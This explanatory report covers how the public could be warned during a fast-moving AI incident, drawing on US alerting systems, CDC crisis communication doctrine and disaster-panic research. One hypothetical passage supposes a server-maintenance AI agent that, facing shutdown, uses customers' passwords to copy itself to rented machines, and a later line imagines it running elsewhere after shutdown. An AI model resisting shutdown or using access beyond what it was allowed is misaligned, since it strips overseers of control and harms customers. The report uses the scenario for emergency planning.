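# Telling the Public What Is Happening During a Fast-Moving AI Incident

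## What a fast-moving AI incident is and how public warnings reach people

A fast-moving AI incident is actual or imminent harm that an AI system causes or drives and that develops faster than ordinary investigation and press work can follow. It might last minutes or several days. In that time, someone has to tell the public what is happening and what to do, which raises the practical questions of who should do it, through what channel, and how fast.

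When a hurricane threatens the United States, the National Weather Service tracks the storm, writes the warning and sends it. No organization is as obviously responsible for warning the public about an AI incident. The first people to notice one may be engineers at the company that built the system, operators at a water plant or doctors in an emergency room, and none of them can send an emergency alert to everyone's phone.

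### Notification, disclosure and warning

"Telling people" about an incident can mean notification, disclosure or warning. Notification is privately telling an authority or an affected organisation that an incident has happened. Disclosure is publishing an account of it. Warning is publicly asking people to protect themselves, for example by boiling water, disconnecting a device or staying indoors.

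An incident can need one of these without the others. In the summer of 2026, hackers attacked public water systems across the United States. On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency announced that attacks had hit utilities in at least seven states that week. In Minnesota the attackers disrupted more than 30 facilities, but officials confirmed that the water was still good and that residents had no need to change how they used it, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *FBI Issues Warning After Cyberattacks On Water Utilities In Seven States* (2026). Despite the word "warning" in the headline, Minnesota residents got disclosure and not a warning. In some towns, though, the hackers affected the water pressure and officials issued boil-water advisories as a precaution, as Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*. Such an advisory is a warning,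 and it works without disclosure because residents have to know to boil the water but can learn later who broke into the pump controls.

Notification alone, without a public warning, makes sense when the public can't do anything to protect itself and publicity would help the attacker. Suppose a developer discovers that someone is using its model to probe a weakness in a particular make of pump controller. The manufacturer and the utilities that own the controller need to know immediately. Publishing the weakness before anyone has a fix would mostly inform other attackers.

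Warnings and disclosures can overlap. In August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, joined the FBI and other agencies in a public advisory about attacks on one family of industrial computers. The advisory was a warning to the engineers who run those machines and a disclosure to everyone else.

The distinction matters mainly because the three acts require different amounts of evidence. A suspicion is enough for a notification, since the recipient can help check it. Thin evidence may also be enough for a warning if the protective action is as easy as boiling water, but a warning to evacuate needs more. There is less excuse for rushing to publish a cause or name a culprit.

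### Four kinds of incident

The water attacks are also the closest real example of an AI-driven cyberattack on essential services. The hackers targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. TechCentral.ie reported that they temporarily cut operators off from their monitoring equipment and locked them out of their own systems. By 6 August the attacks had reached at least a dozen states, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, and officials suspected a link to Iran.

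AI's role is less clear. CISA and its partners described attackers who used AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to scout Siemens controllers and prepare attacks on them. But TechCentral.ie cautioned that these attackers may not be the groups that hit the water systems. Experts told Sabin that AI has cut the time and expertise hackers need to get into such equipment but has not fundamentally changed how they do it.

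A householder cannot stop any of this but can cope with it by following the boil-water notice, drinking stored water, and listening to a battery or hand-crank radio if the power also fails. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) recommends keeping at least a gallon of water per person per day for several days, as Skinner (2026) noted in *FEMA conducts nationwide emergency alert test*.

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own by operating software, might also act outside its developer's control with no attacker involved. Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its servers. When staff try to shut it down, they find that it has used customers' passwords to copy itself to rented machines elsewhere. Those customers can change their passwords, check their bank statements and distrust messages from accounts the agent may control. Anyone with an affected device can unplug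 it. Ordinary people can do little else, but hosting companies, banks and network operators can do much more, so this kind of incident needs quick notification well before it needs a mass warning. An alert to every phone that an AI has escaped, with no advice on what to do, would take up people's attention without helping them protect themselves.

In a mass impersonation of officials, the false messages are themselves the danger. In November 2026, ahead of a nationwide test of broadcast alerts, a viral video purported to show President Trump announcing a 90-day blackout. PolitiFact debunked it, and FEMA had to state that there was "no secret emergency" behind the test, as James (2026) reported in *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today's Emergency Alert Test*. Someone could fake such a video without AI, but AI would make it possible to deceive people on a larger scale. For example, someone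 could use a clone of the mayor's voice to telephone every household in a flooding city and direct them to the wrong bridge. A person who gets a call like that should hang up and check through a channel they choose themselves, such as a number they already had, the city's website or local radio. Correcting the false message is harder for the real mayor, because a genuine correction will sound much like the fake.

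The remaining kind is the release of a biological agent that someone produced with an AI model's help. If an attacker sprayed a germ in a railway station, nobody there would notice. Patients would turn up days later in several cities, a laboratory would identify the disease, and AI's part in it might come to light only when the developer searched its logs. Ordinary people can do a great deal in such an incident. They can stay at home when ill, wear a mask if the disease spreads through the air, learn which symptoms need a doctor, and collect medicine or a vaccine where the health department offers it. They do not need to know that AI was involved to do any of this, although information from the developer might help doctors identify the disease sooner.

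### How these differ from a storm

Warning systems were developed for dangers that officials can mark on a map. The FCC (2026), the federal regulator of broadcasters and carriers, explained in *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* that US phone carriers must deliver an alert to the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile. There are exceptions for older networks and for phones with location services switched off. This precision is very useful in a wildfire, but it doesn't help an official reach everyone who installed a particular software update. The official would have to alert a whole country or find some other way to reach those people.

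An AI incident often has no visible signs, so people can't check a warning the way they can look at the sky after hearing a tornado siren. Someone warned that a rogue agent has their passwords can only look at a screen, which the agent may also be able to reach.

The cause of a fast-moving AI incident may stay uncertain for days. In November 2026 a daylong Microsoft outage was followed by a nationwide halt to flights, bank outages and a leak of JPMorgan Chase customer data. Officials said they had found no evidence of a connection or of malice, and blamed the halt to flights on trouble during an upgrade of old equipment, according to Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*. Americans still wondered whether something larger was behind the events. Anyone writing a public message on the first morning would have had to do so without knowing the answer, whereas storm forecasters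 usually know whether there is a storm before they have to warn people.

A weather agency owns its radars, but the evidence of an AI incident may be in a private company's logs and internal monitoring, which no official can see. The company may then know about the incident before the government does, and it has its own reasons to be careful about what it says.

The incident may also damage or falsify the channels that a warning would use. An attack on phone networks silences phone alerts, and a flood of convincing fakes does something similar by making people doubt the real ones. (Hackers have already broken into alert equipment to send false alarms, without any help from AI.)

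Few incidents would have all of these features. The water attacks happened in particular towns, and a disease spreads in particular places. The runaway agent is the least like a storm.

### The path of an official alert

The American warning system centres on a gateway, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which FEMA runs. Most potential delays occur before an alert reaches IPAWS.

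Before an official alert can go out, somebody has to detect the danger and tell an alerting authority, a body permitted to send such alerts. Nearly all of the thousands of alerting authorities are federal, state, local, tribal or territorial government agencies. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is also one, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, noted in *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)*. AI developers are not alerting authorities, so a company that knows of a danger has to convince an official at one to send an alert.

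The authority then decides whether to send an alert. FEMA sets no criteria for this decision and does not review or approve the wording, so officials on the spot have to use their own judgement. Some reportedly avoid broadcast alerts for fear of causing panic, according to the Congressional Research Service. Others lack access to the gateway, reportedly because of its cost, according to the service's *The Emergency Alert System*. They have to ask a state official to send the alert for them, which takes time.

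Officials then write the alert in FEMA-approved software, mark the area and choose the channels. A phone alert can hold 360 characters, or about sixty words, which have to cover the danger, the place, the protective action and the sender. Carriers must also send a version of at most 90 characters for old networks, though the FCC now proposes to drop this rule.

The software passes the alert to IPAWS, which confirms the sender's identity and checks that the message follows the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format that many networks can read. Neither check tests whether the alert is true. IPAWS then sends the alert at the same time to phone carriers, broadcasters, the government's weather radio network and an internet feed that other services can pick up.

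The phone branch is called Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), and carriers take part voluntarily. *Cell Broadcast* (Skyforest, 2026) recounts that authorities long made little use of telephones for mass warnings because they connected one handset to another. Cell broadcast, the technology that most US carriers use for WEA, works more like radio. Every compatible phone in range of a mast picks up the same transmission, so nobody needs a list of numbers and visitors get the alert as readily as residents. Some carriers repeat the transmission at intervals but others do not, so a driver who enters the area ten minutes later may miss it.

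Other countries use the same technology. European Union law required member states to have a system for warning people through their phones by June 2022. Many chose cell broadcast, while some send text messages to phones in the affected area. Britain launched its cell broadcast service, Emergency Alerts, in 2023, and it reaches phones on 4G and 5G networks. Japan has sent earthquake warnings by cell broadcast since 2007. Its J-Alert system carries government warnings, including those about missiles, by satellite to local loudspeakers, phones and broadcasters.

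Radio and television stations carry alerts through the Emergency Alert System (EAS). They get the full digital version from IPAWS over the internet, and they also monitor one another's broadcasts for coded tones that give the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. A station repeats the alert if the area matches its own. This relay, which engineers call a daisy chain, is old and a little clumsy, but it does not need the internet. Stations choose whether to carry state and local alerts, and most do.

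Public warnings may not reach everyone. Phone users can switch off every class of alert except the national one. An EAS alert reaches only people who have a radio or television on, and streaming services don't have to show it. The Congressional Research Service cites a figure that about half of Americans aged 18 to 34 mainly use streaming and other digital media. The FCC has proposed three goals for alerting: to notify people quickly, to give them instructions, and to let officials keep communicating authoritatively before, during and after an emergency. A phone alert can serve the first two goals, but keeping the public informed during an AI incident that changes by the hour would depend heavily on continued communication from officials.

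### National alerts

A national alert takes priority over other messages, and broadcasters must carry it. The President, the head of FEMA or someone the President designates may order one under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. Until 2021 it was called a "presidential alert," and only the President could order one.

FEMA would send a national alert by two routes simultaneously, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) described in *National Alerts*. One is IPAWS, and the other begins with 77 primary radio stations, which FEMA has equipped with backup communications and generators and can reach over dedicated telephone lines. These stations directly cover more than 90 percent of the population, and other stations relay their signal. The system should let a President address the country within ten minutes. An IPAWS alert is limited to 360 characters of text or two minutes of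 audio, but the primary stations can carry a spoken message of any length. The radio relay may be the better tool for an incident that takes down the internet or needs some explaining.

The statute lets the President use national alerts "at and for such times as he may determine", and the Congressional Research Service concluded that the circumstances that would prompt one remain unclear. After a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, Senator Brian Schatz argued that a real incoming missile would be a perfect case for a national alert. Nobody has said as clearly when a cyberattack or a runaway AI agent would justify one.

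There is no precedent for a real national alert. In August 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that no national alert had ever been sent except as a test. Its January 2026 paper on IPAWS also found that no President had used the gateway for a nationwide alert, and FEMA says the same on its website. This is very probably still true in December 2026, since coverage of the latest nationwide test mentions only earlier tests. FEMA (2026) announced that it had completed that test on 17 November, on radio and television only. The last nationwide test to include phones was in 2023.

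## Theory and doctrine: the CDC's crisis communication manual and models of how people respond to warnings

During an AI incident, officials would have to tell people more than fits in a sixty-word alert, and they would probably turn to advice written for other emergencies. In the United States, a likely choice is Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication (CERC), the doctrine of the federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CERC advises those who speak to the public. Sociologists have studied how people respond to warnings and modelled the steps between hearing one and acting on it.

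### Where CERC came from

In the autumn of 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The CDC developed Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) after both attacks, according to *The Saudi Ministry of Health’s Twitter Communication Strategies and Public Engagement*, a study of the ministry's tweets during COVID-19. The agency published the first CERC manual in 2002 and updated it in 2012, 2014 and 2018, as Sauer, Truelove and colleagues (2021) noted in *A Failure to Communicate*.

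The introduction to the CDC's current manual, *CERC* (2018), combines two older kinds of communication. In crisis communication, an organisation explains an emergency that involves it and may damage its reputation. In risk communication, an expert with nothing at stake helps people weigh a danger such as smoking, usually with plenty of time. A CERC speaker is an expert with a stake in the outcome who must quickly explain, persuade and help people decide. An AI developer whose agent had escaped would be in much the same position, because it would know more about the agent than anyone else and have more to lose.

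Barbara Reynolds, a senior communication adviser at the CDC, and Matthew Seeger, a communication scholar, turned the approach into an academic model in a 2005 paper. Their model divides a crisis into five stages: precrisis, initial event, maintenance, resolution and evaluation. The CDC now uses four phases and recommends evaluating throughout.

### What the CDC asks of a speaker

The six principles of Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) are to be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. The CDC says speed matters because people often come to prefer the source that reached them first. Being right includes telling people what the organisation doesn't know and how it is trying to find out. Being credible means staying honest even when the truth is awkward. A speaker expresses empathy by acknowledging in words what people are going through, and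 promotes action by giving them something useful to do, which calms them and restores some sense of control. Respect makes people more willing to cooperate, especially when they feel vulnerable.

Much of the work comes before a crisis. In the preparation phase, the CDC wants organisations to draft messages and test them on different groups, get to know their partners, and settle who must approve a statement and in what order. The approval order is easy to neglect, but in an AI incident a company's engineers, lawyers and executives might all want to read a draft, and an hour could pass before anyone published it. *CERC: Crisis Communication Plans* (2014), an older CDC chapter, suggests that the trust people build while planning may be worth more than the plan itself.

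A message in the initial phase should express empathy, explain simply who is at risk and from what, give people something to do, and say what the organisation is doing and how it will give updates. For example, a water utility whose pumps have been attacked might write: "We know it is worrying to hear that someone has broken into our controls. Water north of the river may be unsafe, so boil it before you drink it. Our engineers are running the pumps by hand, and we will report again at 6 p.m."

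One of the CDC's own examples of empathy is weaker because it is mostly reassurance. In July 2014 its director, Thomas Frieden, acknowledged that Americans would have concerns about Ebola, then immediately told them that it posed little risk to the general population. A separate CDC checklist, *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, advises officials not to reassure people too much and to aim for calm concern.

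The maintenance phase begins once the first shock has passed. Officials then have time to give background, correct rumours and tailor advice to people's different risks. In the resolution phase they discuss what went wrong, revise their plans and encourage people to prepare for the next emergency while they are still thinking about this one.

The CDC recommends choosing spokespersons from an organisation's respected leaders, provided they know the subject. It advises them to train before an emergency, practise hard questions repeatedly, and stay consistent with everything else the organisation publishes. The agency lists five pitfalls: late information, paternalism, unanswered rumours, mixed messages from several experts, and public power struggles. The last two would be hard to avoid in an AI incident, where a developer, a cybersecurity agency and a governor might all have a reason to speak.

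The CDC manual nominally covers cyber incidents. Its introduction reproduces a federal table of incident types that includes attacks on the internet and on the computers that run critical infrastructure. But the manual's worked examples come from floods, influenza and Ebola.

### Being first when nobody knows the cause

"Be first" and "be right" seem to conflict, because an official who speaks in the first hour may have to guess at the cause, and waiting for investigators to find it means speaking late.

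According to CERC, a statement can be accurate without being complete. Within minutes, officials can accurately state what they know, what they don't know and what they are doing to find out. Emergency managers call this short first message a holding statement, and it should also give the time of the next update. On the first morning of the November 2026 outages, a holding statement might have read: "Flights have stopped nationwide and some banks are offline. We do not know whether the two are connected. Investigators are looking into both, and we will speak again at noon."

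The advice on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic shows what can happen when officials sound surer than the evidence allows. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public that masks were not effective in preventing infection among ordinary people. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, gave similar advice the following week. As Sauer and colleagues pointed out, the evidence for or against masks was limited and studies were under way. Less than a month later the CDC advised people to wear cloth masks, and both men changed their message. They could have said just as quickly that nobody yet knew whether cloth masks helped, that researchers were trying to find out, and that hospitals needed the medical ones.

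This answer has limits because the right protective action sometimes depends on the cause. If a rogue agent is operating people's home devices, people should unplug the devices, but if the cause is a faulty update, they may need to stay connected to receive the repair. Officials who don't know the cause have to look for an action that does little harm in either case. Describing what investigators are doing may also help an attacker who is listening. And if people do trust the first source most, they may also hold on to its mistakes, so a wrong guess in the first hour could be hard to correct.

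### The evidence behind CERC

The CDC describes CERC as an evidence-based framework, but the manual's introduction cites little evidence for the six principles. The reference for the six as a set is a 2010 article by Reynolds, the agency's own adviser. Only "promote action" has a further reference, to a paper about how people recover from trauma. The case for speed relies on the idea that people prefer the source that reaches them first, but the introduction cites no study showing this.

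Outside researchers have mostly used CERC to evaluate messages that officials or journalists had already published. In their systematic review, *Being First, Being Right, and Being Credible Since 2002*, Miller, Collins and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that critics have complained that the framework lacks coherence and unity.

Yotam Ophir of the University of Pennsylvania conducted the most substantial study for H1N1 influenza and Ebola. He analysed 5,006 articles about these two diseases and Zika from leading American newspapers, partly by computer and partly by hand. Newspapers are a sensible source because the CDC depends heavily on the press to pass on its messages, but studying articles can't show whether readers understood or followed the advice.

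In a broader assessment, Sauer and colleagues took each of the six principles and picked out cases from the first ten months of the American response to COVID-19 in which leaders had followed or broken it. They found that federal officials were still playing down the danger more than two months after the first reported US cases. President Trump later admitted that he had done so to avoid causing panic. California's governor urged people to avoid large gatherings and then attended a party. The successes included weekly press conferences at which Maryland's governor and Baltimore's mayor gave simple, specific advice.

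These illustrations are well chosen, but the authors picked them knowing how events had turned out, and they did not measure the effect of any message. For instance, they attribute the public's trust in the Johns Hopkins University dashboard of COVID-19 cases to its being first. The dashboard was also free, comprehensive and regularly updated, and one success is not enough to tell which of these qualities earned the trust.

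Other researchers have questioned the phases. According to *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication and Emotional Appeals*, CERC is based on the assumption that a crisis develops linearly, but COVID-19 kept Singapore in a long maintenance stage as the virus mutated and the government repeatedly tightened and relaxed its rules. *Public Health Messaging About Dengue on Facebook in Singapore* likewise says the framework's fundamental assumption is that crises follow a predictable course. An AI incident would not follow that course either if staff shut down an agent and found it running somewhere else two days later.

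Evidence on how to train spokespersons is scarce too. Miller and colleagues noted that there was little evidence-based guidance on how best to prepare staff for emergency communication. They reviewed the research to inform World Health Organization guidelines, keeping 24 of the 6,720 articles they screened.

None of this work measured whether people protected themselves better because officials followed CERC. The doctrine rests largely on the judgement of experienced communicators, who drew on psychology research and lessons from earlier emergencies. Their judgement may well be good, and much of the advice would be sensible even without testing. But nobody can say how much difference the advice makes, or which of the six principles an official should drop when there isn't time for all of them.

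### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Research on how people respond to warnings dates back to the 1950s and draws on more field data than the CDC's manual. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies for FEMA and described a sequence people typically go through when they receive a warning.

People first have to hear the warning. They may be out of range of the siren, or so used to the television that they no longer listen to it. They then have to understand the warning, which for Mileti and Sorensen means attaching some meaning to it, right or wrong. When told of a flood, one person imagines a wall of water and another ankle-deep water. Some people take a 50 percent chance as a certainty, others as unlikely.

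Next they decide whether to believe the warning. The review found no proof that earlier false alarms generally stop people from believing warnings, though officials often worry that they will. People who believe the warning must also recognize that it applies to them. Then they decide what to do, but something may prevent them from doing it. For example, a family that has decided to leave may stay to look for a missing pet.

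Most people respond to a first warning, and perhaps to a second and a third, by looking for more information. They turn on the news, ring relatives and watch what the neighbours are doing. Researchers call this milling, and it's one reason telephone lines jam after a warning. Mileti and Sorensen found that people check less when the original warning is detailed and officials repeat it often, so officials can shorten the delay before people act, though they can't expect to remove it.

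Mileti and Sorensen's review adds to CERC's advice on uncertainty by recommending that officials explain the uncertainty and then explain why people should act as if the danger were certain. This addresses a difficulty with admitting ignorance, which seems to conflict with the finding that warnings work best when they sound certain and agree with one another. In an AI incident, officials would admit what they don't know about the cause while telling people firmly what protective action to take.

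They considered it impossible to call their model scientific fact, because no single study had measured all its parts together. The order of steps also varies, and some people skip several of them. A teenager, for example, might evacuate for the chance to miss school and party with friends. Ten years later, Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, applied the same ideas to an accident at a nuclear power plant, where the radiation is invisible, as many AI incidents are.

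### The Protective Action Decision Model

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes in more detail what people are trying to work out. The process can start with a warning, a direct sign of danger such as smoke, or the sight of neighbours packing their cars. People have to receive this information, pay attention to it and understand it, which happens largely automatically. They then form impressions of the threat, the actions open to them, and the authorities, companies and others involved, whom they judge by expertise, trustworthiness and responsibility for protecting them. After that, they face a series of questions.

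| Stage | Question | What can stop a person there |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the risk | Is the threat real? | People tend to go on believing that things are normal |
| Assessing the risk | Do I need to protect myself? | The harm seems distant or likely to miss them |
| Searching for an action | What could I do? | They know of nothing, and the warning is vague |
| Assessing the actions | Which is best? | The options are costly, or the plan remains a vague goal |
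| Carrying it out | Do I have to do it now? | They put it off, or lack a car, a safe route or contact with their family |

Warnings can also fail earlier, when people don't hear or understand them. Before a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings, but residents routinely listened to Spanish-language stations. Officials sometimes use terms that many listeners don't know, such as "oxidizer" or "millirem". In an AI incident, "agentic system" or "model weights" might be just as unfamiliar.

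People who can't answer one of the questions look for the answer. They have to work out what information is missing, where to get it, and whether they need it immediately. Boil-water advisories, like the ones that followed the attacks on water systems in 2026, often set off this kind of search. Lindell and Perry observed that such advisories frequently fail to explain whether people should also boil water for making ice, brushing their teeth or washing dishes. If the answers stay unclear, people may keep searching until it is too late to act. But a source with enough credibility or power may get people to act at once without explaining anything.

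According to Lindell and Perry, people who respond badly in a disaster usually do so because of poor information, not faulty thinking. They added that panic is rare, a finding based on decades of field research.

Tests of the model have given mixed results. Most studies have found that people who see a greater risk are more likely to evacuate or prepare, but some have found no connection. The model also predicts that some factors affect behavior only through others. Trust in a source, for example, should affect what people do only by changing how they see the risk. The few studies that tested such chains found that the intermediate step explained only part of the effect. Cost is another weak point. In a survey of 1,115 people in the Netherlands, those who thought that flood preparations would work were more likely to intend to make them, but *Citizens' Perceptions of Flood Hazard Adjustments*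 found no sign that perceived cost deterred people. Lindell and Perry had noted similar results for other hazards and suspected that the actions studied were too inexpensive for cost to matter.

An official can use a model like this to find questions that a draft warning leaves unanswered, but not to predict how many people will get stuck at each stage or for how long. Lindell and Perry knew of no research on how long people take to decide to act, which an official would want to know in an incident that unfolds within an hour. Researchers based these models mainly on storms, floods, eruptions and industrial accidents, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, concluded that no single theory captures everything that affects risk communication.

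### A household without cards or phones

Suppose attackers using AI agents have disrupted card payments and mobile phone service across a state. A couple with two children hear on the radio that "AI-driven attacks are affecting payment and telecommunications infrastructure" and that they should remain vigilant.

They were lucky to hear the warning, since the phone alert that might have reached them needs a working mobile network. But they may not understand the warning. One thinks the voice assistant in the kitchen has become dangerous, while the other thinks of a data leak.

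They have to decide whether the threat is real. Nothing in the house looks wrong, and although the supermarket declined their card that afternoon, cards fail for many reasons. They would normally check the warning by ringing a relative or searching the internet on a phone, but the attack has made both impossible. They may go next door instead, or find a queue at the cash machine and conclude that something is wrong.

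Whether people need to act depends on their circumstances. A family with food at home and some cash can wait. If a child needs a prescription that evening, the family has an urgent problem, and they have not learned from the broadcast how to pay at a pharmacy.

The instruction to "remain vigilant" gives people no specific action to take, so they have to come up with one themselves. They might drive to the bank and withdraw as much as they can, which is reasonable for one family but would empty the cash machines if everybody did it. They could also borrow from a neighbour, or ask the pharmacist to take payment later. They could choose much more easily if they knew whether the trouble would last two hours or four days. Officials may not know that either, but they could say so and give a time for the next broadcast.

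Suppose the couple settle on the pharmacy. One of them has the car and is still at work, and the other has no way to call. Lindell and Perry found that separated families are unlikely to evacuate until they have reunited or agreed where to meet, and this parent might stay at home for a similar reason.

Late that night, when both parents are home, the mobile network comes back for a few minutes and they get a text message that appears to come from their bank. It asks them to confirm their account details so that their card will work again. They have been looking for a second source all evening, and this one answers their question. Unless the broadcast told them how to recognise a genuine message from the bank, they have little reason to doubt it.

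## Field studies of panic and rumor in disasters

Officials who expect people to panic may hold back what they know, so it matters whether people do panic. Lindell and Perry based their description of panic as rare on research that American sociologists began in the late 1940s. According to *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006), federal agencies funded that research partly to learn whether people would panic after a nuclear attack.

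### How researchers study disasters

A field team tries to reach the scene within days, while people still remember what they did and in what order. The researchers interview survivors, rescuers and officials, and may survey a larger sample later. They also collect emergency calls, police logs, photographs and video from the time. Someone who stayed at a desk after an alarm can explain why in an interview, but video is a better guide to how long they stayed.

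Most of these studies took place in the United States. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, a review of the research, cautions against assuming that the findings hold in countries with different cultures, economies and politics.

### What counts as panic

E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, began publishing on panic in 1954. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) sorts the competing definitions into two groups. Some writers use the word for extreme and groundless fear. Others use it for flight in which people drop even their strongest obligations, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. By the second definition, a terrified office worker who walks down the stairs behind a colleague has not panicked.

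Quarantelli concluded that panic is very rare, usually involves a handful of people and ends quickly. Disaster researchers also think people flee in panic only if they see some hope of escape, which would explain why miners trapped by a collapse don't panic.

Stories of panic are much more common than actual panic. In 1938 an American radio drama presented a Martian invasion as news, and a book about the broadcast made it a standard example of mass panic. Quarantelli pointed out that, even by the book's own figures, only 12 percent of the audience even partly believed the invasion was real news. The book's accounts of people fleeing came from newspapers, not from its survey.

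Decades later a Swedish station broadcast a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10 percent had believed any of the programme, fewer than 1 percent had reacted in any way, and nobody had fled.

Quarantelli eventually wanted social scientists to stop using the word "panic". *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (Clarke, 2002) quotes a letter in which he wrote that nearly 700 field studies had produced only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like it. But those studies are not a random sample of disasters, and Clarke acknowledged that nobody had statistical evidence that panic is rare. A strict definition also reduces the number of cases that count. Even so, if people commonly trampled their neighbours to escape, researchers would probably have found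 more than a few marginal cases.

### Fires and crowd crushes

In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the room where staff told customers to leave, and most of them lined up calmly at two side exits. When smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not attack the people ahead of them or overpower weaker ones. Clarke, drawing on an investigation by the sociologist Norris Johnson, concluded that more people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner, whereas officials usually worry that people will feel too much of it.

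Clarke argued that calling crowd crushes panics blames the victims for the failures of designers, managers and police. Eleven people died in 1979 outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati, where about 8,000 were waiting to get in. When the doors opened, some 25 people fell. Those nearby tried to form a cordon around them, but the crowd behind didn't know what had happened and kept pushing. In Ghana in 2001, 130 people died at a football match after police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 and the exits were locked.

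Crowds can be dangerous even when everyone behaves well. In Cincinnati, people at the back moved forward for an ordinary reason and helped to kill people they couldn't see. An official who tells a whole city to collect medicine from two clinics could cause a similar crush.

### The World Trade Center

Researchers have better numbers on the evacuation of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001 than on most disasters. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, telephoned 803 survivors picked at random from lists of people with badges to enter the towers, and interviewed more than 225 people face to face.

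NIST estimated that about 17,400 people were in the two towers when the first plane struck and that roughly 2,150 of them died. Only about 118 of the dead had been below the floors the planes hit. In the north tower, which was hit first, the median time before people began leaving was three minutes on the lower floors and five minutes nearer the impact. People who first looked for more information took longer to leave, an example of the milling described earlier.

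On September 11, 2001, people in the south tower of the World Trade Center had 16 minutes after the first plane hit the north tower before the second hit theirs. At about 9:00 an announcement told them to return to their offices. Another, less than a minute before the second plane hit, told them to leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. More than 90 percent of the tower's survivors had started to leave before the plane hit.

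In a companion report for NIST, Rita Fahy and Guylène Proulx studied accounts that 435 survivors had given to newspapers, broadcasters and websites. Among survivors from the south tower, 96 mentioned hearing the message to stay or go back, and 69 of them ignored it. Across both towers, 154 survivors mentioned that others were calm.

Nobody asked all 435 survivors whether they saw calm people, so the 154 reports of calm don't mean that only about a third saw it. The figure of 69 out of 96 is probably too high an estimate of how many people ignored the announcement, since anyone who obeyed it and died left no account. Fahy and Proulx also warned that journalists may have favored the most dramatic stories. NIST's random sample avoids that bias, but it still consists of survivors, and the interviews began about two years after the attacks.

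Survivors may also use the word "panic" loosely. Clarke described a survivor of a 1999 plane crash in Arkansas who said that "panic set in". The same man had helped widen a hole in the fuselage and let at least six people out before him. A researcher who counted uses of the word would have recorded him as panicking. But someone who did behave badly has a good reason not to mention it in an interview.

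### The London bombings

On 7 July 2005, bombers attacked three Underground trains and a bus in London. Staff ordered the psychologist John Drury and other commuters off the trains that morning, he recalled in *20 years since the London bombings* (Drury, 2025). He was on his way to an exhibition to present research on how people behave in emergency evacuations.

Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *The nature of collective resilience*, analyzed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. They found that selfish behavior was rare and people often helped each other, although most were among strangers and many feared they would die. They explained this by suggesting that shared danger can turn strangers into a group whose members look after one another.

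*Everyone for themselves?* explored the idea further by comparing 21 survivors of various emergencies according to how strongly they had identified with the people around them. The sample is small, and the direction of cause is uncertain because getting help may have led people to remember a stronger sense of unity.

### Elite panic

If the public rarely panics, officials who plan for panic may do harm. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that elites can fear panic, cause it, and panic themselves. They drew on many examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks, but called their argument "evocative, not definitive". The term "elite panic" now mostly refers to officials' fear of public disorder, which leads them to withhold information or try too hard to control people.

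After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005, Louisiana's governor at first made search and rescue the top priority, but within three days she and the mayor had ordered officers to pursue lawbreakers instead. By then newspapers were reporting that armed gangs and looters had taken over parts of the city. The media also reported multiple murders and the rape of children in the Superdome, where thousands had taken shelter, but these reports turned out to be groundless.

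Tierney and colleagues studied two weeks of coverage in three newspapers and argued that the change of orders directly affected the survival chances of people who were still stranded. This is plausible, but they did not estimate how many people died as a result. They also stressed that nobody yet knew how much looting there had been.

Large-scale looting does happen occasionally. In 1989 it broke out on St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo destroyed most of the buildings. Quarantelli investigated and blamed several things, including existing crime and inequality, the collapse of local government, and the fact that people had no idea when help would come. Officials could have reduced that uncertainty by sharing what they knew.

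Katrina is mainly evidence that fear of disorder can divert rescuers. The evidence that it delays warnings comes from other cases. *Fear of Fear* (2003), a column on risk communication consultant Peter Sandman's website, uses "panic panic" to mean officials' own agitation when they wrongly think the public is about to panic. A note added in 2005 reported that officials and experts who knew the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami might be coming had decided not to warn the public for fear of panic. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the plant's operators also played down the danger, partly to limit panic.

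An official who expects a stampede may think a warning could kill more people than the danger itself, so it may seem responsible to wait for certainty or to tell people there is no reason for concern. If the danger turns out to be real, people have less time to act and less reason to believe the next message. Clarke described how the US Army repeatedly assured people living near its chemical weapons sites that nothing could escape. After mustard gas and sarin did escape, the Army told them there had been no danger, and many people stopped trusting its promises.

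Officials may also mistake caution for panic. People outside a danger zone often leave along with those inside it because they dislike risk or don't fully trust the warning. Researchers call this an evacuation shadow. It can clog the roads, but the people leaving are not behaving irrationally.

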